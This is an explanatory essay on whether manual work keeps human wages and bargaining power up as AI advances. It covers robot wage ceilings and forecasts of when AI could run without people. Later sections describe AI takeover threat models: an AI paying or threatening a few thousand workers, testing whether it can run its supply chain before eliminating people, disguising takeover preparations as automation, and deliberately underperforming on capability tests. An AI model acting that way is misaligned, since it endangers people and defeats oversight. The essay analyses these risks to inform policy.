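A bottleneck can't push wages up forever if a robot can do the same work. An employer will pay a person no more than it would cost to get the work done by robot. Some robots also need human help, and if the helper earns the same wage as the worker, the limit is:

wage ceiling = robot's cost per hour / (robot's speed − human help)

The ceiling on human wages depends on the robot's hourly cost, its speed relative to a person's, and how many hours of human help it needs per hour of work. A $30,000 robot that works for 15,000 hours costs $2 an hour, and power, upkeep and light supervision add another $2. If it works at half human speed, an employer needs two robot hours to replace one human hour, so the ceiling is $8 an hour.

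| Change to the robot | Wage ceiling per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $8 |
| Lasts 30,000 hours | $6 |
| Lasts 3,000 hours | $24 |
| Works as fast as a person | $4 |
| Works a fifth as fast | $20 |
| Needs 12 minutes of extra help an hour | $13 |
| Needs 24 minutes | $40 |
| Needs 30 minutes | No ceiling |

In the last row, the robot takes up as much human time as it saves, so it isn't worth using at any wage. Dexterity and judgement therefore support human wages the most, because a robot that lacks them is slow and needs human help. Durability matters a lot if robots wear out within months, but much less once they last for years. The body's low energy use hardly matters, since doubling a robot's electricity use would raise the wage ceiling by only about 16 cents.

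Several modest weaknesses in a robot can protect human wages better than a single serious one. If a robot lasts 7,500 hours, works at a quarter of human speed and needs six extra minutes of human help an hour, the wage ceiling is $40. Any one of those weaknesses alone would put the ceiling at $16 or less.

Today's robots are much more expensive than the one in the example. Agility Robotics' next Digit, including software and maintenance, would cost about $13 an hour if it worked 6,000 hours a year for five years. If it worked at half human speed, the ceiling on human wages would be about $25 an hour. American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, according to Forethought, so the robot would undercut only the best paid. If it worked only a single shift, or 2,000 hours a year, the ceiling would be $76.

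The ceiling would fall from $25 to $8 after about five doublings of total production if each doubling cut costs by 20%, as Todd assumes. Those doublings could take five years in a boom. But Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that the average price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000. At that pace, the ceiling would take more than 20 years to reach $8.

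The ceiling that robots set on labor costs includes taxes and benefits, so take-home pay would be lower. If the legal minimum wage is above the ceiling, people will lose their jobs instead of taking a pay cut. Wages also take time to fall to the ceiling, because robot owners can charge nearly as much as the workers their robots replace while factories are still building the first tens of millions of robots.

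### AI as the foreman

Before robots can do most manual work, AI could make manual workers more productive, a stage Forethought calls AI-directed human labour. Workers would carry phones or other sensors that let an AI system watch and advise them as they work. The system could also use the recordings to redesign whole factories, and could coordinate many people on a large project by changing the plan whenever something runs late.

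Forethought estimates the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

- about 2 from better workers, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average
- about 3 from better firms, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average
- about 2 from more workers, as people leave office jobs for manual ones

Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10 and presents as a rough guess. This estimate is probably too high. Part of top firms' lead comes from better workers, so the first two factors overlap. Another part comes from better machines, which advice can't replace. Builders would also need ten times as many bricks to build ten times as much.

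Even if output per worker rose sixfold, wages might not rise with it. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. If it takes the simple ones, the rest of the job requires more expertise, and pay tends to rise. For example, many travel agents lost their jobs to booking websites, but average weekly pay at American travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. If the machine takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

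AI that directs workers on the job could raise or lower an electrician's wages. It would spare the electrician paperwork, but it could also tell a novice which wire to cut, and much of an electrician's pay reflects years spent learning such things. A plasterer's wages are safer because AI can describe how to move the trowel but can't give a beginner the practice.

### When office workers pick up tools

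Forethought's third factor is good for output but bad for manual workers' pay, because it means more competition for their jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), an economic model of workers who lose their jobs to AI, describes pay in the occupations they move into with a simple curve:

new wage / old wage = (old workforce / new workforce)¹ᐟᵉ

Here e measures how easily employers can absorb extra people. Suppose 30% of workers have physical jobs and a third of the other workers join them, so that the physical workforce grows by 78%. The wage falls by 44% if e is 1 and by 25% if e is 2. Demand for physical work would have to grow by 78% to keep the wage where it was.

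Cheap mental work could create some of that demand. Körding and Marinescu's *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of a restaurant that uses AI for marketing and food purchasing, which makes its human staff more productive. In their main simulation, such productivity gains raise wages at first. Wages fall once AI has taken over most mental tasks and too many people are sharing the same kitchens, vans and tools.

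This rise and fall is a possibility rather than a forecast, since Kording and Marinescu chose two of the model's settings specifically to illustrate it. When they gave physical work a larger role in the economy, wages rose throughout. When the amount of AI doubled every six months instead of staying fixed, wages rose and then levelled off. Doubling the stock of physical equipment raised the peak, which suggests that governments worried about crowding should encourage investment in workshops and machinery. The main simulation keeps the stock of equipment fixed, so it describes the years before robots become plentiful.

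In a smaller example, American telephone companies automated their operators' work between about 1920 and 1940. The economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the operators found other work but mostly at lower pay.

Crowding would affect some manual workers more than others. In many places, an electrician needs several years of training and a licence, while a warehouse or cleaning company can put a new recruit to work within days. Former office workers would therefore push down pay first in jobs that already pay badly.

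### When machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens to wages in the very long run. He assumes that computers can eventually do all valuable work, including physical work through the machines they control, and that computing power grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets in which workers earn what they add to output.

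Under these assumptions, machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People can still work, but the robot ceiling now applies to every job, so they earn at most what the computing power needed to replace them would cost. Wages stay above zero because computing power is never free, but they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

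Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in a world without such AI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. He notes that the argument fails if the zone must compete with machines for something scarce, such as land. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, add that Restrepo compares full automation with none. Workers today already benefit from partial automation, so full automation could still leave them worse off than they are now. The owners of AI could also become powerful enough to stop paying workers what they contribute.

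Until machines can do every task, people who do the remaining ones may earn a large premium. If the only obstacle is a missing idea in software, the premium disappears as soon as someone finds it. Manual workers would have more warning, because companies would still have to build the robots. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) likewise finds that wages can rise if investment keeps ahead of automation, but collapse as automation becomes complete. In the paper's scenarios, full automation takes five or 20 years.

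*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one of Restrepo's assumptions, making physical work far harder to automate than mental work. In this version, labour keeps a fixed share of income forever if some essential physical task can never be automated. In the paper's numerical example, machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and labour receives half of all income in between.

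Bara's 92-year estimate for physical work is unreliable because it rests on a unit error. His introduction puts the world's AI computing power at 10²² operations per second, but his example uses the same number per year. With the error corrected, his formula gives about six years. That estimate isn't a sound forecast either, because it covers only half a million workers and treats manual skill as purely a matter of computing power.

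### The last 1%

People could also stay employed for decades because machines never fully automate their jobs. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* when that would be good for workers. A lawyer freed from reviewing documents can spend more time on strategy, so the service improves as it gets cheaper. The lawyer stays busy if that attracts enough new clients, but otherwise fewer lawyers do the remaining work.

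As machines do more of a job, demand has to grow more to keep everyone employed. When machines do 90% of the work, customers have to buy ten times as much, and at 99%, 100 times as much. Few households want 100 times as many roof repairs, so many roofers would have to move to another trade and do the share of its work that machines can't do.

Thompson and colleagues cite a study estimating that, for tasks computer vision can already do, such as visual inspection, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A cost that halves every year falls a thousandfold in ten years, so the estimate can apply only to tasks that take very little of anyone's time. A company won't build a special system to save a baker five minutes a day, but if the bakery already has a general-purpose robot, giving it one more task may cost almost nothing.

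The last 1% need not pay well, either. Waymo still needs gig workers to close its taxis' doors, but nearly anyone can do that. Remote control would weaken workers' position further, because an employer in a rich country could hire someone in a poor country to free a stuck robot.

### Customers who want a person

Some customers will pay for a person even if a robot does the job equally well, so the robot ceiling doesn't apply to wages for that work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift towards such work as machines make other things cheap. He includes the work of nurses, teachers, childcare workers and baristas as well as artists. He notes that Starbucks has been hiring more baristas after deciding that it had automated its cafés too much.

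In his experiments, people bid more for an art print when it was the only copy, but the increase was 44% for prints made by people and only 21% for those made with AI. This preference for unique human art is weak evidence that people will prefer human plumbers. Most people who call a plumber just want the leak fixed, and some would rather not have a stranger in the house.

The economist Phil Trammell told Patel that he expects such work to remain a small part of the economy. Singers still receive a negligible share of spending, though a Mongolian in the distant past might have predicted that rich people would one day have all the horses and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. People found new things to buy instead. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) raises a related concern, that buyers may pay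 a high premium for each human-made item without supporting many livelihoods. Personal care is the most likely exception, because it takes many hours and many people want it from a human.

### What manual wages show so far

If cheap mental work were already making manual workers scarce, manual pay should be rising faster than other pay. In the United States it is, but only slightly. Pay and benefits for workers in construction, maintenance and natural resources rose 3.7% in 2025, compared with 3.4% for all civilian workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026). On $60,000 a year, the difference is less than $200. Wages in private construction, mining and farming jobs alone rose 4.0%.

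Data centres have greatly helped some trades. *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in states where companies are building many of them, pay for skilled tradespeople is growing faster than pay in homebuilding. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) links the projects to worse labour shortages and higher costs for homes and businesses. *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) quotes a Google manager as saying that "hundreds of thousands" of trades jobs are unfilled, though Google gains if more people train for them.

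This is a building boom, which raises pay in the trades whether or not AI has made mental work cheap. The effect could end when construction slows. Retirements and tighter immigration rules may also be pushing up pay. The figures are therefore weak evidence for a lasting bottleneck.

There is also no sign yet of displaced office workers crowding into physical jobs. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises. Construction employment grew by 0.5% in the year to September 2025, while all payroll employment grew by 0.8%, according to Design and Build With Metal's *Construction Employment Increases By 19,000 In September As Wages Rise Too* (2025). The economics blog Noahpinion describes a 2026 study that found companies adopting more AI tend to hire people rather than replace them. With few office workers displaced, there is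 little to cause crowding. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data, so these figures can't rule out later crowding. For now, there are also too few robots to hold down pay across a whole economy.

### High pay for a few

The data-centre boom shows how a bottleneck can make some workers much better off without helping most people. If a million American electricians earned $300,000 each, together they would receive only about 1% of the country's national income. Their pay would be high because there were so few of them. If ten million people could do the same work, the economy would depend on electricians just as much, but each would be easy to replace.

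Most people have bargaining power only if employers need a large share of the population and have no cheaper substitute. Physical work could meet the first condition for years after AI takes over office work, since the world can't quickly build billions of robots. It meets the second only where workers are hard to replace or act together, for instance by striking. Employers could need millions of care workers and still pay each one little, because thousands of former office workers could take that person's job next week.

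## When could AI systems run without human hands?

Ajeya Cotra guesses that AI systems depend on tens of millions of people to mine their materials, make their chips and keep their power on. She thinks AI systems will probably need no people within 10 years, while Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years below 10%. Most people could lose their bargaining power well before then, because a few thousand remaining workers would be much easier for an AI system, or whoever controls it, to pay, persuade or threaten than tens of millions.

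### From the quartz mine to the data centre

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone that she considers clearer than "artificial general intelligence". AI is self-sufficient if its chips, power plants, factories and robots could keep it running and keep producing more copies of it indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died.

AI systems need power and repairs to keep running. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* explains that electricity would soon stop without people, because gas and coal plants need constant supplies of fuel. Solar panels would last for decades, but data centres strain the equipment connected to them. When a data centre trains a new model, all its chips work in unison. Fortune (2026) reports that power demand as large as a city's can appear or vanish within seconds, and that connected equipment struggles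 to absorb these swings. Robots would have to find and replace whatever failed.

The AI systems could at first grow by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips. After that they would need more chips. Cotra describes robots mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and building new data centres and power plants. A data centre can be running within a year, but the energy infrastructure for it can take a decade, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. Globaia's map of this supply chain has 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

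Progress in automating one of the 109 stages is closely linked to progress in the others. A robot that could repair pumps in a quartz plant could probably repair them in a chip factory too, so one advance in robotics might automate dozens of stages. If the stages were independent, and each had a 99% chance of running without people by some date, the chance that all of them would be ready by then would be only about one in three.

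Self-sufficiency also depends on how widely people have deployed the technology. If everyone died while people still ran the power stations by hand, AI systems might have the skills to run them but no robots there to do the work. Cotra doubts this gap would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies are eager to automate and could buy any supplier that lagged.

At the start of 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of the year. She imagined an AI system so capable that it could reorganise industry using the roughly 10,000 humanoids then made each year, or other existing machines. With less than four weeks left in the year, this hasn't happened. Her scenario still illustrates how much the number of robots needed depends on the intelligence of the AI directing them.

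### When people only get in the way

A later post in Planned Obsolescence sets out three thresholds for any part of the economy. Each depends on what would happen if people stopped working in it.

| Threshold | What happens to output if all the people stop |
|---|---|
| None reached yet | It falls to zero |
| Adequacy | It collapses, but the machines still produce something |
| Parity | It falls, but by less than if the AI systems stopped |
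| Supremacy | It rises |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Although yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, they would fall to zero without farmers to use those machines. Chess is well past supremacy, because a person helping a chess program can only slow it down.

The milestone of self-sufficient AI is close to that of adequacy in AI production, which covers all the work of making and running AI systems. AI production supremacy comes much later, when the whole chain would work better without people. Cotra reasons that by then machines would have mastered so many physical and scientific skills that people could not help with any goal that has a measurable physical result, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. The only physical work left for people would be work that customers want a person to do.

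She expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including operating a robot. She thinks the main remaining work would then be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Lee expects most of the delay at that stage.

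### Ten years or fifty

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee used the same definition of self-sufficient AI, but their forecasts differed by decades. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient.

They disagree partly about robot bodies. Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands or last long enough, while Cotra thinks poor control is the bigger problem. Lee expects that making 100 million to a billion affordable, repairable robots will take 10 to 20 years after someone has a prototype with all the abilities of a person. That range is plausible, because factories that started at 10,000 robots a year and doubled their output annually would have made 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. But if factories were already making 200,000 less capable humanoids a year when the prototype appeared, and could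 switch to the new design quickly, the same growth would produce the first 100 million in about nine years.

Lee's argument about repair is stronger for companies than for AI systems left on their own. A company won't buy a robot that breaks every week if a person is cheaper. After everyone had died, there would be no people to hire instead, so a robot that spent half its time in the workshop could still be worth having, though the AI systems would need twice as many robots.

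Lee's best argument concerns rare tasks in scattered places. Robots might do 99% of the work in a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%. Others have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. These people can't all live in one town, and Lee thinks they would add up to far more than a few thousand. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could learn many rare jobs at once, much as language models learned to write essays and code from the same broad training. AI systems without people would also have fewer jobs to fill, since they could abandon farms, clothing factories and any mine they could replace with a more convenient one.

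Another obstacle is tacit knowledge, which skilled people use but have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

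Cotra expects AI systems to learn much of this from the job while people are still doing it, because companies would profit from automating it. Lee wasn't sure they would profit, since replacing a chip factory's staff would save some wages but might not make the factory any faster. The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the United States has trouble finding enough trained people for new chip factories, so automation could let companies build more of them. Lee accepted that companies will try to automate the work.

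AI-directed human labour could speed up this transfer of knowledge, so AI systems may learn to operate without skilled workers during the period when they depend on them most. A technician who wears a camera and earpiece to take instructions from an AI is also recording what an experienced worker does when something goes wrong.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about how much greater intelligence would help. Cotra expects future systems to read the textbooks, do a new job badly at first and then work it out by trial and error. But some trials are slow. A wafer spends around three months in a modern chip factory, so even a brilliant AI system would see the results of a complete run only about four times a year, though it could test many settings in each run.

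Lee gives good reasons to expect self-sufficient AI a decade or more after robots can do most manual work. But if robots reach that point in the next few years, self-sufficiency could still come within 20 years, and his estimate of under 10% for this looks too low given recent progress in robot control. Cotra's date looks too early, because work on robots, mines, power plants and chip factories would all have to go well in the same decade.

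### How many people AI still needs

Cotra thinks a weaker measure may be more useful to governments: the number of people AI systems need to keep going. She guesses that it is tens of millions today, and Lee agrees, but nobody has counted. She would like researchers to go through the supply chain stage by stage, record what people and robots do at each one, and track how the total number of people changes.

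The number of people AI systems need could fall a long way before robots can do everything. Lee thinks AI could direct a society of people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots replaced them, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He believes this would take tens of millions of people. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would do most of the work and only thousands of people would do the rest.

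A fall to thousands would change what it takes to win people's cooperation. Suppose an AI system, or a company that controls one, pays each worker $200,000 a year:

| People needed | Annual pay | Share of the world's population |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | $6 trillion | 1 in 270 |
| 1 million | $200 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| 5,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 1.6 million |

Only a very rich state could consider paying $6 trillion, but $1 billion is less than 1% of the annual revenue that Cotra forecast for three AI companies at the end of 2026. Five thousand people would also be easier to guard or threaten than 30 million. Even if everybody else refused, several thousand of the world's eight billion people would probably help an AI system for money or out of conviction.

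AI systems already hire people on a small scale. A website called RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay for physical errands. Semafor reports that one agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. By mid-February, more than 518,000 people had signed up but the site had only about 11,000 job ads, or about one for every 47 people, according to WIRED figures cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. The company says in its Y Combinator profile that it has since moved on to projects such as an AI-managed laundromat.

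Many of those people probably signed up out of curiosity, and counting pigeons in Washington is very different from keeping a power grid running. Still, the site easily found people willing to work for a machine.

### Does being needed give people power?

Residual leverage is the bargaining power people keep because some necessary work still needs human bodies. Being needed doesn't guarantee that power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for most of their wealth but still held them by force. To use their leverage, workers must be able to coordinate, hard to replace and willing to accept the consequences of refusing to work.

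Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this as a bargain over resources between people and an AI system that doesn't care about them. A deal can leave people at least as well off as they were before AI only if:

share of resources people need < share of output AI would lose without their help + share of output people could destroy

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before. A deal that keeps people at least that well off is then possible as long as the AI system would lose more than a fifth of its output without human help. If it would lose only a tenth, people would also need to be able to destroy more than another tenth, for instance by cutting off its power.

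The threat of damage weakens as AI systems produce more. An attack that would destroy a tenth of their output today would destroy a hundredth once output had grown tenfold. If output doubled every year, that growth would take a little over three years.

People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. If the AI system can buy the same help from several groups, they undercut one another until each receives no more than it would have without a deal, however much the AI system depends on the work. People on RentAHuman are in this position, with 47 of them for each ad.

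A few thousand irreplaceable people would do much better. Engineers at a chokepoint in chip production might be able to stop the whole chain, and a small group can coordinate more easily than millions. But only that group would have the leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small group that controls something the AI system needs stays better off until the system is almost independent, while everyone else has to rely on the system's goodwill much earlier. How the rest of humanity fared would depend partly on how the small group treated them.

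Refusal also does people more harm as they come to rely on AI themselves. If hospitals, banks and delivery networks run on it, switching it off hurts their patients and customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal right to stop a system but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Power-station workers who went on strike against an AI system would also cut off electricity to their own homes. Backup systems, and staff who still know how to use them, would make such a strike less harmful.

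Dependence on human workers gives people more time, and it gives an AI system a reason not to kill them. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that a system that killed everyone would destroy the workforce that keeps its data centres running. Before taking that risk, it would have to test whether it could run its entire supply chain alone. People should be able to see such tests, because they would involve real mines and factories.

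Even if people saw preparations for a takeover, they might mistake them for ordinary automation, because companies have their own reasons to build mines and chip factories that run without people. An AI system that needs human workers also has to keep them alive, but it doesn't have to leave them in charge. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes David Dalrymple as putting human extinction 10 to 20 years away, but an irrecoverable loss of control perhaps only one to five years away.

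People could use the time to settle terms with AI systems while they can still halt the development of more independent ones. A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour today's bargain later, so Mohseni recommends building ways to bind AI systems to future terms before those systems need people less. He also warns against deciding when to halt from capability tests alone. An AI system that expects people to stop it once it is too capable has a reason to do badly on the tests, even if it means them no harm. The number of people still working in the mines, power plants and chip factories would be harder for it to hide.

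His most pessimistic results rest on assumptions that could be wrong. One is that the AI system always has a use for more resources. If it had little use for what people have, it might leave them alone once it no longer needed them. If it cared enough about people, they could do well without any leverage.

### Routes that skip the humanoid

Forecasts based on humanoids could miss a quicker route. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* proposes an automated machine shop, the Autofac, in which an AI model controls a robot arm that makes parts for further machine shops. The model could learn from thousands of books and many hours of video about metalworking. People would answer its questions, and every Autofac would receive each answer. If total human help stayed the same, ten doublings in the number of Autofacs would cut the help available to each one to about a thousandth. A machine shop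 can make gears and frames but not computer chips, so the Autofac would automate only part of the production chain.

Cotra also takes much smaller machines seriously. She imagines superintelligent AI directing people and robots in laboratories to create something partly biological that can copy itself. AI systems might eventually run on microscopic, bacteria-like machines that would copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

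Small things can copy themselves faster partly because they have more surface area for their weight, so they take in material more quickly. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it doubled every three hours and never ran short of food, its descendants would weigh over a million tonnes after ten days. Real bacteria run short of food or something else they need long before that.

Living things show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but it doesn't follow that anyone could get such machines to build a power plant. Forethought notes that bacteria may be too simple to produce complex machinery unless AI systems can send them instructions. Nobody has made an artificial replicator that works this way. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way, but that it could take decades. He suggests that robots may also need a very different technology to match the human body. Aircraft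 outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch.

This route is the hardest part of the forecast to estimate because it depends on inventions that no one can yet describe in detail. Cotra doesn't think anyone can assign it a very low probability. If it worked, the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands would matter much less. The early laboratory work would probably still need people, though they might not know what they were helping to make.

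### Citizens and the owners of robots

Most people's leverage today is over governments and employers, and people could lose that leverage while AI systems still needed thousands of technicians. A government that owned enough robots could stop needing most of its citizens, even if the robots kept breaking down and some people were still needed to repair them.

Governments have long relied on their people for taxes and soldiers, and Binder thinks this has helped keep governments accountable. He compares a fully automated country to an oil state, whose rulers can ignore the public because their money comes from oil. Competition would push governments toward full automation. If an automated economy doubled its output every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. Workers would also lose leverage over companies, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025)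 describes this happening to trade unions once employers have AI alternatives.

Soldiers also limit what rulers can do, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises researchers' warnings that leaders could replace such people with AI systems, which would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Developers could train military AI to refuse illegal orders, but citizens would then depend on whoever trained it.

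Oil money doesn't always make a government ignore its people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its voters still decide how to use the revenue. Citizens elsewhere could try to secure a similar claim on the output of robots, through taxes, public ownership or limits on automated armies, and they would have a better chance while their government still needed their labour.
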